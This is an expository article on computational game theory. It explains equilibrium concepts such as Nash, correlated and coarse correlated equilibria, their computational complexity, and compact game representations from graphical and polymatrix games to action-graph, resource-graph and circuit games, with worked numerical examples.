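# Computational game theory: compact ways to describe large games, and the equilibria that can be computed from them

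## What a game is, and what counts as solving it

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do, such as auctions, poker hands and traffic at a junction. Computational game theory is the part that overlaps with computer science. Its researchers look for short ways to describe these situations and for algorithms that find sensible play, and they try to prove that some of these computations must be slow. Sensible play can be defined in several ways, and the choice of definition greatly affects how hard it is to compute.

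### Players, actions and payoffs

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player likes the outcome. The *normal form* is a table of every player's payoff for every combination, where each player chooses without seeing the others' choices.

Chicken is a convenient small example. Two drivers, Alice and Bob, head straight for each other, and each can yield or dare. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gave the game these payoffs, with Alice's number first:

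| | Bob yields | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Alice dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A driver does best by daring when the other yields, and a crash is the worst result for both. The drivers may also randomise. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and the standard assumption is that players care about their average payoff under it.

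### Nash equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of independent strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Write $\sigma_i$ for player $i$'s strategy, $\sigma_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s average payoff. The condition is

$$u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}) \ge u_i(b_i,\sigma_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } b_i.$$

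It is enough to check single actions, because a mixture can never do better than the best action in it.

Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields. In the third, both randomise. If Bob yields with probability $p$, Alice averages $6p + 2(1-p)$ by yielding and $7p$ by daring. These are equal at $p = 2/3$, so when each driver yields with probability $2/3$, neither can gain by changing strategy, and each averages 4⅔.

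Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can randomize over their actions. His theorem does not give an efficient method for finding one, as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) notes, and later work showed that finding one is hard in general.

Why anyone would play a Nash equilibrium is a separate problem. Alice should play her part only if she expects Bob to play his, Bob should play his only if he expects Alice to play hers, and so on. Aumann called this reasoning "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". In Chicken, Alice prefers the equilibrium in which she dares and Bob prefers the one in which he dares, so if each plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, both dare and they crash.

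### Correlated equilibrium

Suppose instead that a trusted mediator draws a combination of actions from a publicly known distribution $p$ and privately tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if nobody gains by disobeying, given that the others obey:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i}) - u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } i,\ a_i,\ b_i.$$

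Here $a_i$ is the action the player hears, $b_i$ is any alternative, and $a_{-i}$ runs over the actions the others might have heard. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' recommendations are independent. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, uses a traffic light as an example of a correlated equilibrium. A driver who sees green can infer that the cross traffic sees red, and does best to go.

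In Chicken, suppose the mediator picks (yield, yield), (yield, dare) or (dare, yield) with probability one third each. If Alice hears "dare", she knows Bob heard "yield", so daring gives her 7 and yielding gives her 6. If she hears "yield", Bob is equally likely to have heard either word, so yielding gives her (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and daring gives her (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Alice therefore does best to obey if Bob obeys, and by symmetry the same is true for Bob. When both obey, each gets 5 on average.

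Drivers choosing independently cannot produce this distribution. Each driver dares one time in three, so independent drivers would crash one time in nine, but under the mediator's scheme they never crash. A public lottery among the Nash equilibria cannot match the scheme either, because the drivers' combined payoffs are 9, 9 and 9⅓ in the three Nash equilibria and 10 under the scheme. The mediator can raise the total further by choosing (yield, yield) half the time and each of the two outcomes where only one driver dares a quarter of the time. Each driver then gets 5.25 on average. A driver told to yield is now indifferent between yielding and daring, so any more weight on (yield, yield) would break the equilibrium.

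Players can reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Aumann proved that if they start from the same prior beliefs, and it is common knowledge that each maximises average payoff given what they know, then their play, as an outside observer would describe it, forms a correlated equilibrium. According to Forges and Ray (2024) in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*, common knowledge of rationality without a shared prior leads only to rationalizability, a much weaker concept that excludes only actions no reasonable belief could justify. In Chicken, it excludes neither action.

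### Coarse correlated equilibrium

A *coarse correlated equilibrium* has a looser condition. Each player must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation, and the only alternative is one fixed action:

$$\sum_{a} p(a)\,\big[u_i(a) - u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } i,\ b_i.$$

With two actions per player, the two kinds of correlated equilibrium coincide. Always daring differs from obeying only when the recommendation was to yield, so the two conditions compare the same things. A gap opens at three actions. Forges and Ray review an example by Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial, who proposed the concept in 1978:

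| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only correlated equilibrium is (Top, Left), which pays 3 each. Suppose instead that the mediator chooses each of the three diagonal cells with equal probability. Agreeing in advance to follow the mediator pays the row player (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4 on average, while the best fixed action pays only 8/3. The same figures hold for the column player, so both agree. But a row player who heard "Bottom" before deciding would refuse, since Top pays more than Bottom in every column.

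The weakness of coarse correlated equilibrium is that it can have players choosing actions that no sensible player would choose on reflection. Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, proved that, given some technical conditions, correlated equilibrium is the only solution concept that never recommends an outright inferior action, treats duplicate actions as interchangeable, and keeps a recommendation that is right in each of two games when players are unsure which of the two they face. Coarse correlated equilibrium fails the first requirement, and researchers still use it largely because simple learning procedures reach it. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one. Roughgarden describes a trade-off in which the larger sets are easier to compute with but predict less.

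### Two-player zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so with two players a single matrix $A$ of Alice's payoffs describes everything. Suppose Alice has to announce her mixed strategy $x$ before Bob picks his strategy $y$. This looks like a handicap, because Bob can adapt. John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* shows that it costs her nothing:

$$\max_x \min_y\, x^{\top}\!A\,y \;=\; \min_y \max_x\, x^{\top}\!A\,y.$$

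The common number is the *value* of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. Even if Alice announces that she will play each action a third of the time, Bob's expected payoff is 0 whatever he plays.

One proof uses linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints. Bob replies second and never needs to mix, so Alice can maximise a number $v$ subject to $v \le \sum_i A_{ij}x_i$ for every column $j$, which guarantees her an average of at least $v$ whichever column he picks. Bob's problem is the corresponding minimisation. The two programs are duals, so by a standard theorem they have the same optimum. Computers solve linear programs efficiently, so the proof also gives a practical algorithm.

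An optimal strategy therefore guarantees Alice the value against any opponent. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both are optimal, so equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. If Alice takes her strategy from one equilibrium and Bob takes his from another, the result is still an equilibrium with the same payoff.

Chicken, which is not zero-sum, has neither property. If the drivers play strategies from different pure equilibria, they can crash. Alice's strategy from the randomised equilibrium averages 4⅔ when Bob plays his part of that equilibrium, but only 1⅓ if he dares. Moving first is also an advantage, because if one driver visibly commits to daring, the other's best reply is to yield. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the best strategy for a player who commits first, against an opponent who observes the commitment and responds optimally.

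The restriction to two players matters as much as the restriction to zero-sum payoffs. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has only one action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. The new game is exactly as hard to solve as the original.

### Measuring how far play is from equilibrium

Algorithms often find only an *approximate* or *epsilon equilibrium*, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For Chicken, this means dividing the payoffs by 7. If both drivers yield for certain, each could gain 1/7 by daring, so mutual yielding is an epsilon equilibrium with ε of about 0.14. Chicken has no exact equilibrium in which both drivers yield for certain, and in general a small ε doesn't guarantee that an exact equilibrium is nearby. Scales also vary between authors. Roughgarden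 lets payoffs run from −1 to 1, which doubles ε for the same play.

*Exploitability* is how much a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy beyond the value of the game. In a two-player zero-sum game it equals $v - \min_y x^{\top}\!A\,y$ for Alice's strategy $x$, and it is zero exactly when $x$ is an equilibrium strategy. For example, someone who plays rock half the time and the other two actions a quarter each has an exploitability of 1/4, because constant paper wins half the rounds against them and loses a quarter. Low exploitability limits a player's expected losses, but it doesn't ensure that they take advantage of weak opponents. Playing each action a third of the time has zero exploitability, yet it only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while constant paper would win every round.

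In repeated play, a player's *regret* is how much better she would have done in hindsight with one fixed alternative, usually averaged over rounds. Suppose Alice yields four times while Bob yields, yields, dares and yields. She earns 20 but would have earned 21 by always daring, so her regret is 1/4 per round. This calculation holds Bob's moves fixed, but if he reacts to what he sees, he might have moved differently had Alice dared. Regret is still useful for finding equilibria. When every player's average regret is at most ε, the record of their joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within ε, because the two conditions are the same inequality.

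### The size of the table

Chicken's normal form has eight numbers. With $n$ players and $m$ actions each, there are $m^n$ combinations of actions and $n$ payoffs for each, so the table holds $n \times m^n$ numbers. With two actions each, three players need 24 numbers, ten need 10,240, twenty need 20,971,520, and thirty need more than 32 billion.

The description of some equilibria also grows with the number of players. *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (2025) gives the linear program for correlated equilibrium, which has one unknown per combination of actions. With twenty players and two actions each, the program has 1,048,576 unknowns but only 40 incentive constraints. A Nash equilibrium of the same game can be written as twenty probabilities, one per player, but is in general hard to find.

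Real situations with many participants usually have regularities. A commuter's delay, for instance, depends on how many others take the same road and hardly at all on who they are. A *compact representation* uses such regularities to describe a game in far less space than its normal form takes, and still lets anyone calculate the payoffs.

### Easy and hard problems

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Computer scientists use this as their working definition of "efficient". The linear program for correlated equilibrium takes polynomial time in the size of the table, which is its input, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players. Solving the program is therefore efficient by this definition but impractical for thirty players.

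*NP* is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, a school timetable without clashes may take a very long time to find but is quick to check. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed as unsolved on November 28, 2026.

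*PPAD* is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists and the difficulty is finding it. These problems can be pictured as points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. One point, the start, has an arrow out and none in, and the task is to find a point where a path ends. The path from the start must end, because there are finitely many points and returning to a visited one would require an extra arrow into it. But a short program can define the arrows for an enormous number of points, and nobody has found a general method much better than following them one by one, which can take a very long time. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class. Most researchers believe that some problems in PPAD have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

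### Kinds of evidence

Proofs can show what holds for every game of a given kind, but not whether the games people play resemble the worst case or whether players behave as the theory assumes. Roughgarden warns that a fast algorithm for computing an equilibrium is not evidence that players will find one, since people do not make decisions by anything like linear programming. He adds that computational hardness may not be the main problem with Nash equilibrium, because it predicts play poorly in a game with many equilibria, even when all of them are easy to compute.

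Computer experiments measure how long an algorithm runs on particular games and how exploitable its answer is. The results apply to other games only to the extent that those games are similar. In games too large for anyone to calculate exploitability, researchers have tested programs in matches against expert humans. A win shows that the program beat those opponents over the hands they played, but a cleverer opponent might still find a weakness.

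Deploying a method, for example in patrol schedules or auctions, tests whether it can handle messy data and institutional constraints. The method's effect is hard to measure, however, because the same airport or auction rarely runs without it under otherwise equal conditions.

Behavioural tests can show whether people play as an equilibrium concept predicts, but even a clear result can be hard to interpret. In the laboratory experiments that Forges and Ray review, a large majority of subjects follow a mediator's recommendations, as correlated equilibrium predicts. Subjects may do so because it is in their interest or out of simple deference, and their recorded choices look the same in both cases.

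## Compact forms for games played in one simultaneous move

The normal form of a game with twenty players and two actions each contains 20,971,520 payoffs. These are often repetitive, because many combinations of actions differ only in ways that don't affect a given player's payoff. Each compact form exploits one regularity of this kind. If the twenty-player game has the right regularity, any of the first few forms below describes it in fewer than 2,000 numbers. The shorter description doesn't change the game, so the equilibria stay the same.

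### Graphical games

A salesperson competes mainly with salespeople in adjacent regions, and a computer in a network may share its load only with the machines next to it. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2001) used examples like these to introduce the *graphical game*. Each player is a point, and a line joins two players if either one's action can directly change the other's payoff. A player's payoff table needs entries only for the combinations of her own and her neighbours' actions. If each of $n$ players has $m$ actions and $k$ neighbours, the whole game takes $n \times m^{k+1}$ numbers to describe.

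In the twenty-player example, each player has three neighbours, which gives $2^4 = 16$ entries per player and 320 in all. With forty players the total is 640, whereas the normal form has about 44 trillion entries.

The graph shows only whose actions enter whose payoff table, so players who are not neighbours can still affect each other indirectly. If one company cuts its price, its direct competitors may respond, and their competitors may respond in turn.

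Any game can be written as a graphical game by joining every pair of players, but then each player's table is as large as in the normal form. Even one player with many neighbors can need a very large table. In a game with one manager and nineteen employees, each with two actions, the manager's payoff might depend on everyone's action, while each employee's payoff depends only on their own action and the manager's. Each employee's table then has four entries, and the manager's has 1,048,576.

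Whether real games have small neighbourhoods is an empirical question. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2005), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, argue that a company usually bases its decisions on a limited number of known rivals, and they believe that very many important games in economics are like this. They offer this as a judgement and did not measure any markets. However, they think graphs with no loops rarely arise in practice.

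### Polymatrix games

In a *polymatrix game* every player may affect every other, but only through pairwise interactions. Each pair plays its own two-player game, and a player's payoff is the sum over her pairs:

$$u_i(a) = \sum_{j \ne i} p^{ij}(a_i, a_j).$$

In a polymatrix game, each player picks one action and uses it in all her two-player games at once. Twenty players form 190 pairs. If each player has two actions, each pair needs two payoffs for each of four action combinations, so the game takes $190 \times 8 = 1{,}520$ numbers. With $n$ players and $m$ actions each, it takes $n(n-1)m^2$ numbers, which grows only with the square of the number of players.

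Polymatrix games are older than computational game theory. Janovskaja (1968) studied their equilibria in *Equilibrium points in polymatrix games*, and Howson (1972), in *Equilibria of Polymatrix Games*, gave a method for constructing one, which proved that they exist.

The pairwise form cannot represent payoffs that depend on a combination of other people's choices. If three people benefit from a project only when all three contribute, no sum of two-person payoffs can reproduce their payoffs. A graphical game can represent them with a table of eight entries for each person.

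Pairwise structure also makes some games much easier to solve. The dummy third player who can make any two-player game zero-sum usually doesn't fit the polymatrix form, because the dummy's payoff depends on the other two players' joint choice and is not a sum of pairwise payoffs. Cai, Candogan and colleagues, in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, proved that if the payoffs of all players in a polymatrix game always add up to zero, a single linear program finds a Nash equilibrium:

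$$\min_{y,w} \sum_i w_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i \ge p_i(s, y_{-i}) \ \text{ for every player } i \text{ and action } s.$$

Here $y$ lists everyone's mixed strategies, $p_i(s, y_{-i})$ is player $i$'s average payoff from action $s$ against the others' strategies, and $w_i$ is at least the best payoff she could get against them. The constraints are linear because each payoff is a sum over pairs of players. In a general three-player game, the constraints would contain products of two players' probabilities. Since the players' payoffs sum to zero, the total of the $w_i$ is at least the total that players could gain by deviating. The total of the $w_i$ can be zero exactly when $y$ is a Nash equilibrium.

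In one example, each evader picks an exit and each inspector watches one exit in her own area. An inspector earns one unit for each evader she catches, and an evader who gets through earns one unit. The payoffs always add up to the number of evaders, so subtracting a constant makes the whole game zero-sum, although the games between individual pairs are not.

Some convenient properties of two-player zero-sum games can fail with three players. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each show a coin, and Alice can only show heads. Alice wins a unit from Bob if their coins match and loses one to him otherwise. Bob likewise wins a unit from Carol if their coins match and loses one to her otherwise. If Carol shows heads, Bob gets zero whatever he does. He can show tails, which gives Alice, Bob and Carol −1, 0 and 1, or he can flip his coin, which gives them all zero on average. Both are Nash equilibria,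 so the game has no single value for Alice.

### Symmetric and anonymous games

In a *symmetric game*, all players have the same actions and the same payoff rule, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many others chose each action. With 20 players and two actions, the number of others choosing the first action ranges from 0 to 19. Each action needs 20 payoffs, so 40 numbers describe the game.

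The general size is

$$m \binom{n+m-2}{m-1},$$

where the binomial coefficient counts the ways the other $n-1$ players can divide themselves among $m$ actions. For a fixed number of actions this is polynomial in the number of players, but the power rises with the number of actions. Twenty players with ten actions each need about 69 million numbers. That is a tiny fraction of the $2 \times 10^{21}$ in the normal form but a lot for anyone to specify.

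In an *anonymous game*, each player's payoff still depends only on her own action and on how many other players choose each action, but each player has her own payoff rule. Commuters may all care how crowded a train is, for example, though some may mind more than others. With 20 players and 40 numbers per rule, describing the game takes 800 numbers.

Symmetric and graphical forms exploit different kinds of structure. In *Action-Graph Games*, Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat (2011) point out that when any nontrivial symmetric game is written as a graphical game, the graph connects every pair of players. The 40-number game therefore needs all 20,971,520 entries again in graphical form.

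### Congestion and potential games

Robert Rosenthal introduced *congestion games* in 1973. Each action in such a game is a choice of one or more facilities, such as roads. If $k$ players use facility $j$, each incurs a cost $K_j(k)$, and a player's total cost is the sum over the facilities she uses. A game with $n$ players and $m$ facilities can be described by $nm$ costs and a list of the facilities in each action.

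Suppose twenty commuters choose between a bridge, which takes as many minutes as it has drivers, and a tunnel, which always takes 12 minutes. This game can be described with 40 travel times, one for each road and each number of drivers from 1 to 20. If everyone starts on the bridge, the trip takes 20 minutes, and one driver can save 8 by switching to the tunnel. Others follow, one at a time, until 12 remain on the bridge. Nobody can then gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium without randomising.

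Rosenthal's argument shows that this always happens. For a combination of actions $a$, let $\#(j,a)$ be the number of players using facility $j$, and define

$$\Phi(a) = \sum_j \sum_{k=1}^{\#(j,a)} K_j(k).$$

$\Phi$ is the sum of the costs the players would face on arrival if they came to each facility one by one. The order of arrival doesn't affect the sum, so we can treat a player who is about to switch as the last to have arrived. Her switch removes her cost at the old facility from $\Phi$ and adds her cost at the new one, so $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as her own cost does. When the first driver leaves the bridge, $\Phi$ falls from 210 to 202, matching the 8 minutes she saves.

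Each improving switch lowers $\Phi$, so the players never return to an earlier combination. There are finitely many combinations, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only where no player can gain by switching alone. In large games this may take exponentially many switches. The argument depends on players switching one at a time. If all twenty drivers left the bridge together, it would be empty and they would all want to go back.

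A game is a *potential game* if there is a function of all the players' actions that, whenever one player switches action, changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. Chicken is one example. Its potential can be 0 when both drivers yield, −1 when they crash, and a maximum of 1 at the two equilibria in which exactly one driver dares. Every potential game can be rewritten as a congestion game, but Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat note that the standard conversion can need exponentially many facilities.

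Some games cannot be written as congestion games. Every congestion game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, but rock-paper-scissors has no such equilibrium, so no choice of facilities and costs reproduces it.

### Action-graph games

Each form so far can be very short for one kind of game but useless for a similar kind. *Computing Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (Bhat and Leyton-Brown, 2004) proposed a more general form, the *action-graph game*. Action-graph games grew out of *local-effect games*, in which all players share the same actions and each action's payoff is a sum of effects from nearby actions.

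In an action-graph game, the nodes of the graph are actions, joined by arrows. Each player chooses one of the actions available to her. Her payoff depends on that action and on how many players chose each action with an arrow leading into it. An arrow can run from an action to itself, so a player's payoff can depend on how many others made the same choice.

Action-graph games exploit *context-specific independence*, meaning that whether one player affects another can depend on what they both choose. In a graphical game, each player's neighbours are fixed, whatever anyone chooses. *Action-Graph Games* gives the example of people choosing a field of study and a level of education. Someone training as an economist competes with others at the same level in economics or a related field, and with economists one level above or below. If twenty people choose among thirteen such options and at most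 five options affect each one, the action graph needs at most 552,552 payoffs. A representation that used only the game's symmetry would need about 1.8 billion.

The general bound works the same way. If at most $I$ arrows lead into any action, each action needs one payoff for every way the other $n-1$ players can divide themselves among those $I$ actions and "anywhere else". With $|A|$ distinct actions, the total is at most

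$$|A| \binom{n-1+I}{I},$$

which is polynomial in $n$ if $I$ is fixed. An action-graph game can represent any game at all, and it never needs more payoffs than the normal form.

#### The coffee-shop game and function nodes

Suppose twenty entrepreneurs each decide whether to open a coffee shop and, if so, on which block of a five-by-six grid. Each one's payoff depends on how many rivals open on the same block, how many on surrounding blocks, and how many elsewhere in the grid.

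The normal form has 31 actions per player and about $1.3 \times 10^{31}$ payoffs. A plain action graph still leaves too many, about $5.7 \times 10^{14}$, because every block affects every other and the graph must record the exact number of shops on each of the 30 blocks. Most of these payoffs are duplicates, since a shop's payoff depends only on three totals.

Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat remove the duplicates with *function nodes*. A function node is an extra point in the graph that no player can choose, and its value is calculated from the points leading into it. For each block they add one node for the total number of shops on surrounding blocks and another for the total further away. The payoff for that block then depends only on these two totals and the number of shops on the block itself. The other nineteen players can divide among "same block", "nearby", "further away" and "no shop"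 in 1,540 ways, so the game needs $30 \times 1{,}540 = 46{,}200$ payoffs. With $B$ blocks and $n$ players, the number of payoffs is $Bn(n+1)(n+2)/6$.

Function nodes can perform other calculations, such as finding the highest bid in an auction. *Computational Analysis of Perfect-Information Position Auctions* (2014) uses action graphs to model sales of ranked advertising slots, a real market in which payoffs have the required structure.

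#### What action graphs can encode

Action-graph games can encode all the earlier forms without increasing the order of their size, although some need extra machinery.

- **Graphical games:** each player gets a separate cluster of action points, and arrows run between the clusters of neighbours.
- **Symmetric games:** all players share the same action points, and arrows join every pair of points.
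- **Anonymous games:** each player gets her own copy of every action, so that payoffs can differ between players. A function node then counts everyone who chose any copy of a given action.
- **Congestion games:** one function node counts the users of each facility and another converts the count into a cost. A player's payoff is minus the sum of the costs of the facilities she uses.
- **Polymatrix games:** function nodes hold the payoffs from each two-player game, and each player adds up her own.

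The last two cases need payoffs written as weighted sums, since otherwise the additive structure would be lost and the payoff table would be large. With weighted sums, action graphs can also handle games that fit none of the earlier forms. In one example, players incur congestion costs and also earn an arbitrary reward that depends on the set of facilities they choose.

The sizes for twenty players and two actions are as follows. The congestion game is the one with the bridge and the tunnel.

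| Form | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal form | $20 \times 2^{20}$ | 20,971,520 |
| Polymatrix | $190 \times 8$ | 1,520 |
| Anonymous | $20 \times 2 \times 20$ | 800 |
| Graphical, 3 neighbours each | $20 \times 2^4$ | 320 |
| Symmetric | $2 \times 20$ | 40 |
| Congestion | $2 \times 20$ | 40 |

These counts are not a ranking, because each form suits different games.

### Calculating average payoffs

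It is easy to describe a game briefly if we don't need to compute with the description. Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat observe that we could give every interesting game a short ID number, which would be far smaller than any table, but we would have to look up the full game to calculate anything. Proving that a description is small is therefore not enough, and we need a separate argument that we can compute with it.

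The most important computation is the *expected-utility problem*, which is to calculate a player's average payoff when everyone uses given mixed strategies. Checking whether a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium requires solving it, and most algorithms that search for equilibria solve it repeatedly. The obvious method adds up the player's payoffs at every combination of the other players' actions, weighting each by the combination's probability. With nineteen opponents and two actions each, there are 524,288 combinations, even if the game can be described with only 40 numbers.

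Action-graph games allow a much shorter calculation by *dynamic programming*, which builds a large answer from stored answers to smaller problems. Suppose Alice has opened a shop, and three rivals independently choose the same block with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. Only the number who do so affects her. We add the rivals one at a time and update the probability of each count:

| Rivals included | 0 on the block | 1 | 2 | 3 |
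|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | | |
| First (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |
| First two (0.2 added) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| All three (0.4 added) | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

Each new entry combines two old ones. Exactly one of the three rivals chooses the block if exactly one of the first two does and the third does not, with probability $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$, or if neither of the first two does and the third does, with probability $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, for a total of 0.46. If Alice earns 10, 6, 3 or 0 with zero, one, two or three rivals on her block, her average payoff is $2.4 + 2.76 + 0.78 + 0 = 5.94$.

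This saves little computation with three rivals, since there are only eight combinations. With nineteen rivals, finding the probabilities of all twenty counts takes 380 multiplications.

The full algorithm first lumps together all actions that cannot affect the payoff of the player's chosen action. It then tracks a count for each remaining action, adding the opponents one by one. Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat proved that it runs in time polynomial in the size of the action-graph description. It extends to function nodes if each player's contribution can be added separately, as with totals and maximums. Arbitrary function nodes can break the method, because the effect of one player's action may depend on everyone else's.

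The expected-utility problem can also be solved in polynomial time for older forms, among which *Multilinear Games* lists graphical, polymatrix and symmetric games. Finding a Nash equilibrium is much harder, and remains PPAD-complete for action-graph games. Computing expected utility quickly still helps, because it lets us reduce the problem to finding an equilibrium of a two-player game of polynomial size without writing out the full payoff table.

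### Solving tree-shaped graphical games

Equilibria are easy to find on some graphs, such as trees. A *tree* is a connected graph without loops, so there is exactly one path between any two players. Kearns, Littman and Singh gave an algorithm for games on trees, *TreeNash*, that works inward from the leaves (the players with only one neighbor) and then back out.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol run shops on a street, with Bob in the middle, and each opens early or late. Alice wants the same hours as Bob, and Carol wants different ones. Bob gains 2 by matching Alice and 1 by matching Carol. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be their probabilities of opening early.

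1. **Alice.** For each possible $b$, record which values of $a$ are best for Alice. If $b$ is above ½ she opens early, if it is below ½ she opens late, and at exactly ½ any $a$ will do.
2. **Bob.** For each pair of $c$ and $b$, check whether some $a$ from Alice's list makes $b$ a best choice for Bob. If $b = 1$, then $a = 1$, and Bob is right to open early whatever Carol does, because Alice matters more to him. The same reasoning works for $b = 0$. At $b = ½$ Bob must be indifferent, which requires $a = ¾ - c/2$, and this is always a valid probability. No other $b$ works. Record the possible values of $b$, with the $a$ that supports each.
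3. **Carol.** Keep the values of $c$ that are best for her against some recorded $b$. If $b = 1$, for example, she opens late.
4. **Back again.** Choose one of Carol's surviving options and read off the values that support it. Taking $c = 0$ with $b = 1$ gives $a = 1$, so Alice and Bob open early and Carol opens late.

Other choices in the last step give the mirror-image equilibrium and a family of equilibria in which Bob opens early half the time. The tables contain every equilibrium of the game. On a larger tree, each player combines the tables from all the neighbours further out and passes one table inward. Players need to communicate only with their neighbours, so they could run the algorithm themselves.

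Probabilities vary continuously, so a table over all of them has infinitely many entries. One version of the algorithm describes the tables exactly as collections of rectangles, but the number of rectangles can grow exponentially with the number of players. The other restricts probabilities to an evenly spaced grid and accepts approximate best responses. Kearns, Littman and Singh proved that, for every exact equilibrium, this version finds an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium close to it. The required grid spacing depends on $\varepsilon$ and the size of the largest neighbourhood, but not on the total number of players.

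The theorem's constants lead to very large tables. With payoffs between −1 and 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 and neighbourhoods of four including the player herself, the theorem requires a spacing of about 0.0001, or roughly a hundred million entries per table. An illustration with eight players used a spacing of 0.01 instead.

Their theorem also describes the running time as polynomial in the size of the game, but this holds only if neighbourhoods stay below some fixed size. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (Ortiz, 2014) gives the running time as linear in the number of players and of order $2^{k^2}$ in the neighbourhood size $k$, while each payoff table has only $2^k$ entries. *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations* (2016) gives approximation methods for tree-shaped games with a limited number of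 actions.

For a graph with loops, we can merge groups of players into single players until the graph becomes a tree. A merged player's actions are all the combinations of its members' actions, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of players in the largest group. Ortiz and Kearns also adapted the algorithm to run directly on graphs with loops, as a heuristic called NashProp.

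Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello proved that deciding whether a graphical game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises is NP-complete, even if every player has a bounded number of neighbours. The problem can be solved efficiently if the graph also has bounded *treewidth*, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree.

### Resource-graph games

All the forms above list each player's actions one by one, and sometimes that list is too long. A driver crossing a ten-by-ten grid of blocks from corner to corner has 184,756 shortest routes, although they use only 220 street segments. In *Resource Graph Games*, Jiang, Chan and Leyton-Brown (2017) avoid the list by letting players choose sets of *resources*, such as street segments, and using linear constraints to define which sets are valid. For a route, the main constraint is that a driver who enters a junction along the way must also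 leave it.

Each resource contributes to the payoff of whoever chooses it. The contribution depends on how many players chose that resource and the resources with arrows leading into it, and a player's payoff is the sum. With $|A|$ resources, at most $I$ arrows into each, and $\ell_i$ constraints for player $i$, the size is of order

$$|A|\left(n^I + \sum_i \ell_i\right),$$

while each player may have up to $2^{|A|}$ possible choices. If each player must choose exactly one resource, the result is an action-graph game. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Resource Graph Games* (2020) shows that congestion games and local-effect games are also special cases.

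A guard who can protect 10 of 100 sites against one attacker has about 17 trillion possible choices. A resource graph describes this game with 300 points, three for each site: one for attacking it, one for protecting it and one for leaving it unprotected. The graph needs the third point because players receive payoffs only from resources they choose, and the guard suffers a loss at sites she didn't protect.

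The guard's mixed strategy is hard even to write down, because it assigns a probability to each of 17 trillion choices. Jiang, Chan and Leyton-Brown instead use the probability that she protects each site, which takes only 100 numbers. If her payoff is linear in her choices, her average payoff depends only on these probabilities, so the shorter description loses nothing relevant.

Linearity can fail if one player's own choices interact, as when two resources are worth more together than apart. Adding resources that stand for combinations restores it, and a polynomial number is always enough. But algorithms must then repeatedly find a player's best valid set of resources, and with the extra constraints this step may take exponential time. A resource-graph game can therefore be easy to write down and still be impractical to solve. Chan and Jiang's *An FPTAS for Computing Nash Equilibrium in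 Resource Graph Games* gives an efficient approximation method for symmetric games with linear payoffs, if a graph built from the resources and constraints has bounded treewidth.

### Circuit games

The most general form is the *circuit game*, which replaces the payoff table with Boolean circuits, networks of simple logical operations on ones and zeros. Schoenebeck and Vadhan studied circuit games alongside graphical games in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*. In *Avoiding the Worst*, Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) give each player one circuit, which takes everyone's actions in binary and outputs that player's payoff as a fraction. Any payoff rule that a computer can calculate quickly can be written as a reasonably small circuit, so this form covers all the others.

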